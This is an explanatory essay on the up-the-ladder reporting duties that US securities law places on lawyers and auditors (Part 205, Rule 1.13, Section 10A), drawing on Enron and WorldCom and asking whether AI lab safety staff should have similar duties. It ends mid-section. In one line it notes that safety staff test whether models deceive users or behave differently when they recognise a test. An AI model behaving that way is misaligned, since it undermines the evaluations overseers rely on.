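# Up-the-ladder reporting duties of lawyers and auditors as a model for AI lab safety staff

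## Why some professionals must report wrongdoing inside a company

Up-the-ladder reporting means taking evidence of wrongdoing to higher and higher levels of an organisation until someone with the power to act on it does so. Most employees in the United States may choose whether to do this, but US securities law requires it of some lawyers and auditors. A lawyer who represents a company before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must report evidence of a serious violation to the company's chief lawyer or chief executive and, if they do not respond properly, to its board of directors. An accounting firm that audits such a company must also report likely illegal acts upwards, and if the company still does nothing about a serious one, the matter goes to the SEC.

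Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety staff to find out how dangerous those models are. These staff can come across evidence of a serious problem long before anyone outside the company does, much as lawyers and auditors can come across fraud. No US law personally requires safety staff to tell anyone. Whether a law should, and what it could borrow from the rules for lawyers and auditors, depends a good deal on why Congress wanted those rules.

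### Who runs a corporation

Shareholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors, which hires the managers who run it. These managers include a chief executive, a chief financial officer and, in most large companies, a general counsel (also called the chief legal officer), who heads the in-house lawyers. Most of the directors usually have other jobs, and they meet only several times a year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) lists the board's usual work as reviewing strategy, choosing and paying the senior executives, evaluating the outside auditor and overseeing the financial statements. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in good faith, with reasonable care and in the interest of the corporation and its shareholders.

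A smaller group of directors, the audit committee, deals with the accounts and with the outside accounting firm that checks them. The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires the members of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. They may be paid as directors, but they may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it in other ways.

This arrangement is weak because directors learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to supervise. An accountant who notices a false entry tells a supervisor whose pay and promotion depend on an executive, and that executive may have ordered the entry. Lawyers face a similar problem. Senator John Edwards, a former trial lawyer, argued in a speech of 18 June 2002 in the Congressional Record (2002) that a corporate lawyer's client is the corporation, but the chief executive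 does the hiring, and lawyers who play squash with the chief executive every week come to think of that person as the client. Bad news can therefore reach several professionals without reaching the directors, who have the authority to act on it.

### Enron and WorldCom

Two corporate failures led Congress to take up what had been a complaint about legal ethics. Enron, a Houston energy trader and then the seventh-largest listed company in the country, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Less than a month earlier, it had admitted overstating four years of earnings by $586 million and leaving $3 billion of obligations out of its public reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), Enron had used thousands of off-the-books entities to inflate its profits and hide its debts, apparently with the approval or advice of its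 accountants, auditors and lawyers. On top of its audit fees, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, billed $5.7 million for consulting on two sets of transactions involving these entities, and then had to audit those transactions.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a senior Enron employee, took her concerns about the company's accounting to Kenneth Lay, the chairman of the board. An Enron official then asked the company's outside lawyers about the risks of dismissing employees who make such allegations, and the lawyers replied that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Senate Judiciary Committee remarked that Enron had looked into whether it could legally fire Watkins but had not considered firing its auditor, Andersen. Watkins went to the authorities only after receiving a subpoena. By then, prosecutors alleged, Andersen's staff had shredded "tons" of documents. Andersen had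 also apparently taken a partner off the Enron account in 2000 after the partner expressed reservations. The committee called this a "corporate code of silence" and complained that the law supported it, since employees had reason to fear reporting even to their own superiors.

WorldCom, a telecommunications company, followed on 25 June 2002, when it announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion out of its expenses. The total of false or unsupported entries later passed $9 billion. WorldCom's largest expense was "line costs", the cost of carrying calls and data over networks. Finance staff first drew down reserves set aside for these bills. When the large reserves ran out, they booked the costs as assets, as if the company had bought something of lasting value. The aim was to report line costs at about 42% of revenue when the true figure was often above 50%.

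*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) examined how the fraud at WorldCom had gone on for three years. The three investigators had joined the board after the fraud came out. They could not interview the chief executive, the chief financial officer or anyone from Andersen, which also audited WorldCom, so their account of who knew what is incomplete, but it is fairly clear about the ordinary staff. People in several accounting and finance groups knew or suspected that the entries were wrong. Some complained to a supervisor and a handful refused to take part, but none took effective action before the spring of 2002, because they believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. The board apparently did not know about the fraud.

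A report that finally reached the board's audit committee ended the fraud at WorldCom. The company's internal auditors, employees who check its books, began examining its capital spending and kept going although Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, discouraged them. Sullivan had directed the false entries and was also partly their boss. The committee acted quickly, the board dismissed Sullivan, and the company told the SEC and the public.

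WorldCom is a strong example for advocates of reporting up, because the board was unaware, the staff were frightened, and action came promptly once the two were in contact. Enron is a much weaker example. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's directors had seen numerous signs of questionable practices over several years and had chosen to ignore them. They had also approved an arrangement under which the chief financial officer ran private funds that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. The directors admitted no mistakes. If the subcommittee was right, a lawyer who reported the evidence to the board would have told it much that it already knew.

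### What Congress changed in 2002

The lawyers' part in these failures took longer to draw attention than the auditors', which was obvious from the start. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), the agency had already announced in 1981 that lawyers who learn of a client's substantial and continuing failure to make required disclosures must take prompt steps to end it, possibly by approaching the directors. Practising lawyers objected strongly, and the SEC never made the principle a general rule. In March 2002, forty legal scholars asked it to try again. The SEC's general counsel answered that a change of that size should come from Congress.

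Edwards took up the invitation on 10 July, two weeks after WorldCom's announcement, when he and Senators Jon Corzine and Mike Enzi offered an amendment to the accounting bill then before the Senate. Enzi, an accountant, had attended months of hearings about his own profession. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2002), he pointed out that a lawyer had probably drafted the documents for almost every one of the transactions at issue, and said that evidence of a serious violation should go to the board and not only to upper management.

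The American Bar Association lobbied against the amendment, arguing that the states already regulate lawyers. Koniak, Cohen and Cramton (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley*, thought Congress was right not to believe this. As recently as August 2001, the association had refused to let lawyers disclose a client's fraud under its model rules, and the three law professors knew of only a few cases in which a state had disciplined a big-firm securities lawyer who had not first been convicted of a crime. They are open critics of the bar, but the 2001 refusal is a matter of record.

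Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, required the SEC to write the up-the-ladder rule for lawyers within 180 days. Auditors already had a reporting duty under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, so for them Congress concentrated on independence. It barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and made the audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the firms. The Act requires audit committees to create a channel through which employees can raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously, and section 806 protects employees of listed companies who provide evidence of fraud.

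### Up and out, duty and right

*Reporting up* means taking a concern to higher levels inside the organisation, ending with the board, while *reporting out* means taking it to a regulator or anyone else outside. Section 307 requires only reporting up, and Enzi reassured the Senate that everything the amendment required of a lawyer would happen within the corporation.

*Noisy withdrawal* lies between the two. A professional resigns from an engagement and signals to outsiders that something is wrong, without necessarily saying what. In November 2002 the SEC proposed requiring lawyers to do this in some circumstances and to notify the agency. Law firms and bar associations sent many letters of protest, as Koniak and colleagues relate, because a regulator that learns of such a resignation knows where to start looking.

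Auditors may have to report outside the company because their loyalties differ from a lawyer's. In a speech on 10 July, Senator Carl Levin quoted the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *United States v. Arthur Young*, which described the lawyer as the client's confidential adviser and the independent auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its stockholders and the investing public (Congressional Record, 2002). A client who pays for confidential advice has grounds to feel betrayed if the adviser goes to the government, but a company that hires an auditor knows from the start that the auditor's job is to vouch for it to outsiders.

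Lawyers and auditors can both act as *gatekeepers*, professionals whose cooperation a company needs and who can prevent misconduct by withholding it. Auditors are the clearest example, because a company cannot keep its shares on the public market without audited accounts. A gatekeeper has some power even before reporting anything, since threatening to refuse a signature may be enough to stop the misconduct.

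A duty to report differs from a right to report. A lawyer with a duty to report may face discipline for seeing evidence of wrongdoing and saying nothing. A right to report lets employees decide whether to speak and prohibits the employer from retaliating if they do. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes a duty, while section 806 grants a right. The law can provide either one alone or both together. Enron received advice that Texas law did not protect Watkins when she went to Lay. At WorldCom, the accounting staff feared dismissal. A right to report would have addressed that fear, at least on paper, but a duty alone would have left them afraid of retaliation if they spoke and legal penalties if they did not.

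### What safety staff do and what they learn

Safety staff at a frontier developer assess, reduce or monitor the dangers of its models. Before a release, some test whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. Others train models to refuse dangerous requests, build systems that detect misuse, or investigate what went wrong after an incident. Many developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks. Safety staff do much of the checking of whether a new model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. Managers then decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

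This work gives safety staff knowledge that outsiders lack. They see alarming test results on models that nobody outside the company has used. They know when a safeguard failed under attack, or when the company cut testing short to meet a launch date. They can also compare the company's public claims about a model with its test results. This puts them in roughly the position of the WorldCom accountants who could see both the real and the reported line costs. Outsiders, including most regulators, depend largely on what the developer chooses or is legally required to disclose.

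In other respects, safety staff have little in common with lawyers or auditors. Lawyers and certified public accountants need a state licence to practise, and the SEC can censure them or suspend or permanently bar them from practising before it. Safety researchers come from machine learning, computer security, biology and policy work, and no body licenses them, sets standards for them or hears complaints against them. A researcher who keeps quiet about a dangerous result therefore has no licence to lose. Safety researchers are also not gatekeepers in the way auditors are, because no US law requires their signature before a model is released. Their nearest counterparts in the scandals of 2002 may be WorldCom's internal auditors, who were salaried employees and answered in part to the executive whose work they were checking. Neither section 307 nor section 10A covers internal auditors.

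There are four main positions on what the law should do about people in this situation. The first is that safety staff should have a personal duty to report serious dangers up, as far as the board if necessary. The second is that they should also have to resign or report outside the company if it does not respond. The third is that the law should protect safety staff who speak up, inside or outside the company, without requiring them to. The fourth is that the duties should fall on companies and independent outside auditors, so that less depends on the courage of individual employees.

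## How a lawyer must report up under Part 205 and Rule 1.13

A lawyer who finds evidence of wrongdoing at a listed American company usually answers to two sets of rules. Part 205 is the SEC's code of conduct for lawyers. Rule 1.13 is one of the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, and it binds lawyers only in the form their state has adopted. Part 205 is more detailed and requires lawyers to report on less evidence, but Rule 1.13 also covers lawyers for private companies, charities and any other organisation.

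Part 205 carries out Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires minimum standards for lawyers who practise before the SEC "in any way" on behalf of issuers, the companies whose securities bring them under SEC rules. Section 307 also sets the order of reporting, first to the chief lawyer or chief executive and then to the directors. Congress left the SEC to decide how strong the evidence must be and what counts as a proper response. The SEC received 167 comment letters on its November 2002 proposal before the deadline, and adopted a final rule early in 2003 that took effect on 5 August. Most of its changes to the proposal were ones practising lawyers wanted.

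### Which lawyers Part 205 binds

Part 205 applies to lawyers who are "appearing and practicing" before the SEC for an issuer. The rule's definition covers dealing with the agency in any form, representing the company in an investigation, and giving advice on US securities law about a document that the lawyer has notice will go to the agency. It also covers advising that a document need not go to the agency. The rule applies to both in-house lawyers and lawyers at outside firms.

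The rule does not cover people with a law licence who do another job at the company and give it no legal services, or lawyers who draft a contract without knowing that the company will later attach it to a filing. Foreign lawyers can mostly avoid the rule by leaving questions of US law to American colleagues.

The bar association had asked for an even narrower rule, covering only lawyers with significant responsibility for a company's securities compliance or its overall legal compliance. Fifty academics replied that managers would then keep lawyers' signatures on filings to a minimum so that nobody had to report. The SEC's final rule fell somewhere between these positions. An AI company's product-safety lawyer may talk to safety staff every day and know far more about the models than the securities team does, but Part 205 probably does not apply if that lawyer only checks facts for a filing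 and leaves the securities advice to others.

### The trigger and its double negative

The duty begins when a lawyer becomes aware of "evidence of a material violation" by the company or anyone acting for it. The SEC defines this as credible evidence that would make it "unreasonable", in the lawyer's circumstances, for a careful and capable lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. The violation may be past, present or about to happen.

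A lawyer must report when every competent lawyer in the same position would see a reasonable likelihood of a violation. If competent lawyers could disagree about that, the lawyer has no duty to report.

The SEC explained that a violation is "reasonably likely" when it is more than a mere possibility, even if it is not more likely than not. The agency gave no figure, but a lawyer who puts the odds at one in three can hardly wait for proof. That threshold is low, but the evidence must be so clear that no competent lawyer could dismiss it. The test is also objective, so lawyers who have convinced themselves that nothing is wrong must still report if the evidence is plain enough.

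Nearly all the practising lawyers who wrote to the SEC wanted the duty to start only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation. Richard Painter, a law professor, proposed a sliding scale in which a possible violation would go to the chief legal officer, a likely one would go to the board, and a near-certain one would require noisy withdrawal. The SEC kept a single standard, under which gossip and hearsay do not count, but allowed for the lawyer's circumstances, including experience, time pressure, familiarity with the client and access to colleagues. It is hard to say how much leeway this gives, though a junior lawyer checking a filing overnight presumably gets more than a partner who has advised the company for ten years.

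A "material violation" can be a breach of federal or state securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty, or a "similar" violation of any other federal or state law. The rule does not define "similar". The SEC relied on two Supreme Court decisions for the meaning of "material". Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on how probable it is and how large it would be. This second test could matter a lot for AI companies, whose worst risks are very large but improbable, or at least of unknown probability.

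Some things a safety researcher might worry about do not trigger Part 205. The SEC left out violations of foreign law, so a breach of the European Union's AI Act would not by itself require a lawyer to report. A dangerous model would not require it either, if building and selling the model broke no law and the company had told investors nothing false about it.

### From the chief legal officer to the board

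The lawyer must make the first report "forthwith", either to the chief legal officer or to that officer and the chief executive together. Section 307 would have allowed a report to the chief executive alone, but Part 205 does not.

A lawyer can report up by phone, with no written record. The SEC had proposed making lawyers and chief legal officers document reports and responses, partly because people tend to handle such matters more thoughtfully when they have to write them down, and partly because a record would protect the lawyer in a later lawsuit. Almost all the commenters objected. Objectors argued that managers would stop speaking candidly, and an association of corporate counsel warned that the records would give the company's opponents in court a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence." The SEC dropped the requirement, remarking that prudent lawyers would often keep records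 anyway. When they do not, it will be difficult to establish years later who told whom what.

The chief legal officer must then make whatever inquiry seems reasonably appropriate. An officer who concludes that there was no violation must tell the reporting lawyer and explain why. Otherwise, the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly and keep the lawyer informed. The proposed rule would have required the officer to "ensure" a proper response. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab objected that a chief legal officer typically cannot discipline other executives' staff, or disclose anything on the company's behalf without those executives' agreement.

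The reporting lawyer now has to judge the answer. Part 205 recognises three kinds of "appropriate response", and the lawyer must reasonably believe that the company has given one of them:

- There was no material violation, and none is coming.
- The company has taken suitable steps to stop the violation, prevent it or put it right, and to make a repeat less likely.
- With the consent of the board or a suitable committee, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either substantially carried out that lawyer's recommendations or received advice that it has a "colorable defense".

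A colorable defence is an argument with enough support in fact and law for a lawyer to make it honestly before a court or agency, even if it might not win. This looks like a large loophole, since a company with a weak but respectable defence can satisfy the rule without admitting or changing anything. The SEC requires the board's consent so that a chief legal officer can't quietly hire a friendly lawyer to dispose of a report. Some directors will then at least know about the problem, though they may decide to contest it rather than fix it.

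Many commenters also wanted the lawyer to be able to rely on the chief legal officer's word. The SEC refused to make it decisive, because a company could then answer every report with "there is no material violation" without investigating any of them. The lawyer should expect to see more investigation when the apparent violation is more serious and the evidence is stronger.

If the lawyer does not receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must report the evidence to the audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, the report goes to another committee made up entirely of directors who do not work for the company, or to the full board if there is no such committee. A lawyer who reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, most obviously because both are part of the wrongdoing, may skip them and start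 with the directors.

The audit committee or board is the top of the ladder. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied must explain why to the officers and directors who received the report, and Part 205 then requires nothing more. The lawyer need not resign or tell the SEC, which never adopted its proposals for withdrawal. A lawyer who is fired for reporting may tell the board so. This makes it harder for an executive to block a report by dismissing the lawyer who made it.

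### The committee route and the junior lawyer's duty

A company can set up a different reporting channel, called a *qualified legal compliance committee*. This board committee must include at least one member of the audit committee and at least two other directors who do not work for the company, and it must have written procedures for handling reports confidentially. It can order an investigation, recommend a response by majority vote and notify the SEC if the company fails to carry out its recommendation, but it cannot force the board to act. An existing committee, such as the audit committee, can take on the role if the company assigned it that role before the report arrived.

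This route is much easier for the lawyer. A lawyer who reports to such a committee has met the duty to report and does not have to judge whether the company's response was good enough. The chief legal officer can also pass a report to the committee instead of running an inquiry. The SEC encouraged companies to set up these committees but admitted that it did not know how many would. The committee relieves individual lawyers of what may be the hardest part of the job, telling their own client that its answer is inadequate. But it also means that the one person whom the rule would otherwise require to keep pressing the company no longer has to.

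Junior lawyers also have a lighter duty. A lawyer who works under another lawyer's supervision complies by reporting to the supervisor, who must then take the matter further. Following orders is no excuse for failing to report. If the supervisor does nothing, the junior lawyer may report further up the ladder but does not have to. Lawyers who work directly under the chief legal officer have the full duty.

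Part 205 also has exceptions for lawyers who investigate a report or defend the company against it. Lawyers who investigate for the chief legal officer need not report up themselves if the results reach the board or one of its committees, or if both they and the officer reasonably believe that there was no violation. A law firm and a section of the District of Columbia Bar had warned that companies would be reluctant to hire lawyers to investigate without such an exception.

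### Telling the SEC, and the penalties for silence

Part 205 permits a lawyer to report out to the SEC but does not require it. A lawyer may reveal a client's confidential information to the agency, without the client's consent, as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary for one of three purposes. These are to prevent a material violation likely to do substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, to prevent perjury or fraud on the agency in one of its own proceedings, or to repair such financial harm where the company used the lawyer's services to cause it. The list does not include injury to the public, so a lawyer who feared that a client's AI model would kill people could not rely on this permission unless the client's conduct also threatened financial harm to the company or its investors.

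A lawyer who violates Part 205 faces the civil penalties that the SEC can seek for any violation of the securities laws. The SEC can also discipline the lawyer, from censure to a permanent bar, whatever the lawyer's home state does. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so its force depends largely on the SEC's willingness to bring cases. Shareholders who lost money because a lawyer kept quiet cannot sue the lawyer under Part 205, and a lawyer cannot use it to sue a company that ignored a report.

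### What Rule 1.13 adds

Under both Rule 1.13 and Part 205, the lawyer's client is the organisation, not the executives who give the lawyer instructions. Management usually decides what the organisation wants, even when the lawyer thinks the decision unwise. That changes when someone in the organisation is breaking the law, or breaching a legal duty to the organisation, in a way that is likely to injure it substantially. The SEC pointed to Rule 1.13 as requiring a lawyer in that situation to act in the organisation's best interests and report up.

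However, the lawyer has to *know* about the conduct. In the Model Rules this means actual knowledge, although a disciplinary body can infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer who thinks a violation is reasonably likely would have to report it under Part 205 but may have no duty under Rule 1.13. Rule 1.13 is also less definite about who receives the report. The lawyer must refer the matter to higher authority and, if necessary, to the highest authority that can act for the organisation, usually the board. But a lawyer who reasonably believes that the organisation's interests do not require a referral can handle the matter another way, for instance by persuading the manager concerned to reconsider.

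Rule 1.13 has allowed some disclosure outside the organisation since August 2003, when the bar association reversed the position it had taken two years earlier. A lawyer may disclose only if the highest authority has insisted on clearly illegal conduct or failed to deal with it, and the lawyer reasonably believes that the conduct is reasonably certain to injure the organisation substantially. Even then, the lawyer may reveal only what is necessary to prevent that injury. Lawyers hired to investigate an alleged violation or to defend the organisation against it may not use the exception. Rule 1.13 is stricter than Part 205 in one respect, because a lawyer fired for reporting must try to make sure that the highest authority learns of the firing.

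| | Part 205 | Rule 1.13 (model version) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence from which any competent lawyer would conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely | Actual knowledge of a violation likely to injure the organisation substantially |
| Recipient | Chief legal officer (with or without the chief executive), then the audit committee or board; or a qualified legal compliance committee | Higher authority, and if necessary the highest authority, usually the board |
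| Outside disclosure | Permitted, to the SEC only, mainly to prevent or repair substantial financial harm | Permitted if the highest authority fails to act on a clear violation and substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain |
| Sanction | SEC civil penalties, censure, suspension or a bar from practising before the agency | State discipline, up to loss of the law licence |

Model Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. This could be the more useful exception for a lawyer at an AI company, but "reasonably certain" is a high standard. A test result showing that a model might help some future attacker would probably not meet it.

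Some jurisdictions have changed Rule 1.13. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, requires lawyers to report up and sets a test that is a little easier to meet. The lawyer must know what the person is doing, but need not know that it is illegal and likely to cause substantial injury if the lawyer *should* know this. California forbids the lawyer to reveal confidential information outside the organisation in the course of reporting up, with a main exception for criminal acts likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. Otherwise, if the board will not act, the lawyer can keep arguing or resign. The District of Columbia also requires lawyers to report up and omits Rule 1.13's permission to disclose outside the organisation, although its confidentiality rule permits some disclosure when a client has used the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud.

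Federal rules permit a California lawyer to make disclosures to the SEC that the state forbids. Part 205 is supposed to prevail in such a conflict, and it protects lawyers who comply with it in good faith from discipline under inconsistent state standards. The New York City bar association told the SEC that Congress had never authorised the agency to override state ethics rules, but Koniak and other academics answered that valid federal rules override conflicting state rules under the Constitution. It is also debatable whether a lawyer who goes to the SEC is "complying" with Part 205, which permits the disclosure but does not require it, so a cautious California lawyer would want advice before relying on the protection.

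### When a company files to go public

A private company's lawyers usually answer only to state rules, but filing to go public brings them under Part 205, even before any shares are sold in the offering. This is because the SEC's definition of "issuer" includes any company that has filed a registration statement, the disclosure document for a public offering, which has not yet become effective and which the company has not withdrawn. The definition also covers companies with securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act, as a stock exchange listing requires, and companies that must file regular reports with the SEC.

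A large company usually sends the SEC a confidential draft first, which on the best reading does not count as filing. SEC staff wrote in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) that submitting a draft "is not a filing of a registration statement". They were answering a question about fees, and their answers do not bind the Commission, but Part 205 also depends on whether a company "files or has filed". A law firm makes the same distinction for the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act in a JD Supra note about smaller companies.

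Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the standard form of registration statement. Its lawyers had no duties under Part 205 at that stage unless the company already came under SEC rules in some other way. Those duties began on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly and noted that it had "not yet become effective", which is the situation the definition describes. The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq the next day. From then on Part 205 applied because Anthropic was a listed company, so there was no gap in coverage.

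However, 147 days passed between the confidential draft and the public filing, and only 23 between the public filing and the date it took effect. The second interval can be short because SEC staff ask for the public filing only 15 days or more before a company starts presenting the offering to investors. Lawyers may therefore write and argue over most of a company's first risk disclosures before the federal duty exists. State versions of Rule 1.13 apply throughout, but their trigger is higher. The delay does less harm than it seems to, because a false statement left in the public filing is a new problem on the day the company files it, and lawyers who know about it must then report it.

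In June 2026, OpenAI had filed a confidential draft for a possible IPO but had not decided on timing, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). That draft alone would not have made OpenAI an issuer. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, went public the same month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were listed long before that. Part 205 also applies to a listed company's subsidiaries, so a lawyer at Google DeepMind who prepares part of an Alphabet filing is practising before the SEC on Alphabet's behalf.

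### A misleading sentence about safety testing

Suppose an AI developer filed a registration statement last week containing the sentence "We complete our full set of biological-misuse tests before releasing any model." An in-house securities lawyer checks this against the company's records and finds a message in which the head of testing wrote that the team had run six of its ten tests when the company released its latest model on schedule.

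Part 205 plainly covers this lawyer, who is advising on a document already with the SEC. The message is credible evidence because it comes from the person who ran the tests. It is harder to judge whether the error is material. One competent lawyer might say that four missing tests would not affect anyone's decision to buy shares. Another might say that the company sells itself on safety, and that a single disaster, even an unlikely one, could cost it most of its value. If both views are reasonable, the lawyer has no duty to report, though a sensible lawyer would raise the error anyway. The first view is hard to defend if the rest of the document presents the tests as the company's main protection against catastrophe.

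A complaint about emphasis would be weaker evidence than the test records. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the real filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Reasonable lawyers can disagree about how much space a risk deserves. Under Part 205's double negative, that disagreement normally prevents a duty to report from arising.

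Suppose the lawyer reports to the general counsel. A reply of "we're comfortable with the wording" is not an appropriate response, because it doesn't show that anyone checked. If the general counsel finds that the team had run the other four tests earlier under a different name, there was no violation and the matter ends. If the company instead amends the filing to say that it completes *most* of its tests before release, and corrects what it has told investors elsewhere, that is probably also an appropriate response, and the lawyer's duty ends there. The model stays on the market without the four tests, because the violation was the filing's statement about testing rather than the failure to run them.

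The company could also defend its position and still satisfy Part 205. With the board's consent, it could ask an outside firm to review the evidence, and the firm might advise that "full set" is ambiguous enough for an honest defence. If the general counsel does nothing, the lawyer must go to the audit committee and, if the committee does nothing either, explain to the officers and directors why the response is inadequate. The lawyer may then tell the SEC if investors are likely to suffer substantial financial injury, subject to the doubts about California law.

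Rule 1.13 would give a less certain result. The lawyer knows about the false sentence but would also have to judge whether it was likely to injure the company substantially, and could reasonably decide that speaking privately with the people drafting the filing was enough.

Neither rule places any duty on the head of testing, who knew about the four missing tests before any lawyer did and may never have seen the registration statement. The lawyer learned of the missing tests only because the head of testing happened to mention them in writing.

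## What auditors must report and why they must be independent

The developer's outside auditor might also find the message about the four missing tests. Auditors have their own reporting rule, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress passed in 1995, seven years before it told the SEC to write one for lawyers. The early steps resemble those of Part 205, but the last step is a report to the SEC, and the accounting firm, rather than any individual accountant, must make sure the report gets there.

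### What an auditor has to look for

Auditors check whether a company's financial statements are free of material errors. They aim for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of a guarantee. They must also look for illegal acts, but how hard they must look depends on how an act would affect the accounts.

Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Congress created in 2002, distinguish two kinds of law in *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024). Some laws, such as tax and pension laws, directly determine amounts in the accounts. Auditors must look for misstatements caused by breaches of these laws as thoroughly as they look for ordinary errors and fraud. Other laws govern how a company operates, and breaking them affects the accounts only indirectly, through fines, damages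 or lost business. Auditors must be aware that such breaches are possible, but they normally run no tests designed to find them. Almost any law about the safety of AI models would fall into this second group.

Auditors come across indirect violations because they read board minutes, regulators' letters and lawyers' bills in their ordinary work. They must also ask managers and the audit committee about tips and complaints about the company's financial reporting, including any that employees sent through the committee's whistleblower channel. A complaint that a model is dangerous would not come up in response, because the auditors are asking only about financial reporting. Managers must also tell the auditor in writing about violations whose effects might belong in the accounts, which at least makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know.

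### From a suspicion to the SEC

An auditor's duty under Section 10A (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*) begins when the auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". The duty applies regardless of how the auditor learned of the act or whether it seems large enough to affect the accounts. This threshold is lower than the double negative in Part 205. Section 10A also covers a wider range of laws, because it defines an illegal act as a breach of *any* law or of any regulation with the force of law. A developer's breach of a state AI safety statute would count, and on the plain wording so would a breach of the European Union's AI Act. Breaking a voluntary promise in a safety framework would not count by itself, though misleading investors about it might.

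The auditor must first decide whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. To do this, the auditor questions managers senior to the people involved, if possible, and usually reads contracts and payment records. If the managers cannot show that nothing illegal happened, the auditor consults the company's lawyers or other specialists. The auditor then works out the effect on the accounts, including possible fines, penalties and damages. Even a small illegal payment can be material if it could lead to a large liability or loss of revenue.

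Next, the auditor must tell the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential". If the company then deals with the problem, Section 10A requires nothing more. The auditor must report directly to the full board only when all of the following are true:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements.
- Senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the board has not made them.
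- The auditor reasonably expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard report, the clean opinion that investors expect.

Once the board receives that report, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, whether or not it also resigns.

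Suppose an AI developer certified to a government agency, in order to get paid, that it had run all ten of its biological-misuse tests on a model when it knew it had run only six. A knowingly false certification is illegal, and the developer might have to return the money and pay penalties. In early 2027, the steps could go like this:

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The auditor finds the message about the missing tests in a contract file and starts asking questions. | No fixed limit |
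| Friday 12 February | The auditor decides that the certification was probably illegal, estimates the penalties, and tells management and the audit committee. | As soon as practicable |
| Friday 5 March | The company has not corrected the certification or accounted for the penalties. The auditor concludes that the effect is material and that it cannot give its standard report, and tells the board. | As soon as practicable |
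| Monday 8 March | Last day for the company to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy. | One business day after the board receives the report |
| Tuesday 9 March | If no copy has come, last day for the auditor to send its report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns. | One business day after the company misses its deadline |

Only the last two steps have fixed deadlines. Here they take two business days, after more than a month of inquiry and argument. A slow auditor, or one eager to please the company, could let the argument go on much longer. The company could have kept the matter from reaching the SEC by correcting the certification and accounting properly for the penalties before 5 March. As under Part 205, nobody would have to run the four missing tests. If the contract had been too small to matter to the accounts, the auditor would have told the audit committee and reported no further,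 however dangerous the model was.

An SEC rule implementing Section 10A requires the company to send its notice in writing to the agency's Office of the Chief Accountant. The public does not normally see the notice, because the SEC treats these notices and reports as investigative records. The SEC says they mainly help its enforcement work, though it receives few of them.

Section 10A protects accounting firms from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in the reports they send to the SEC under these provisions. Without that protection, a company could threaten to sue for defamation as soon as its auditor mentioned going to the agency. The protection covers only what is in the report, so shareholders can still sue over a bad audit. If a firm wilfully fails to send a required report, the SEC can impose civil penalties on the firm and anyone else who caused the failure.

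Auditors can also put pressure on a company well before they contact the SEC, because they can withhold a favorable opinion on its accounts, while lawyers have no comparable document to withhold. If an illegal act has a material effect that the company has not properly accounted for or disclosed, the auditor must either object to part of the accounts (a qualified opinion) or reject them as a whole (an adverse opinion). If the company withholds the evidence, the auditor should generally decline to give an opinion. An auditor may withdraw even over an immaterial illegal act if the company refuses to correct it.

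### What outsiders learn when an auditor leaves

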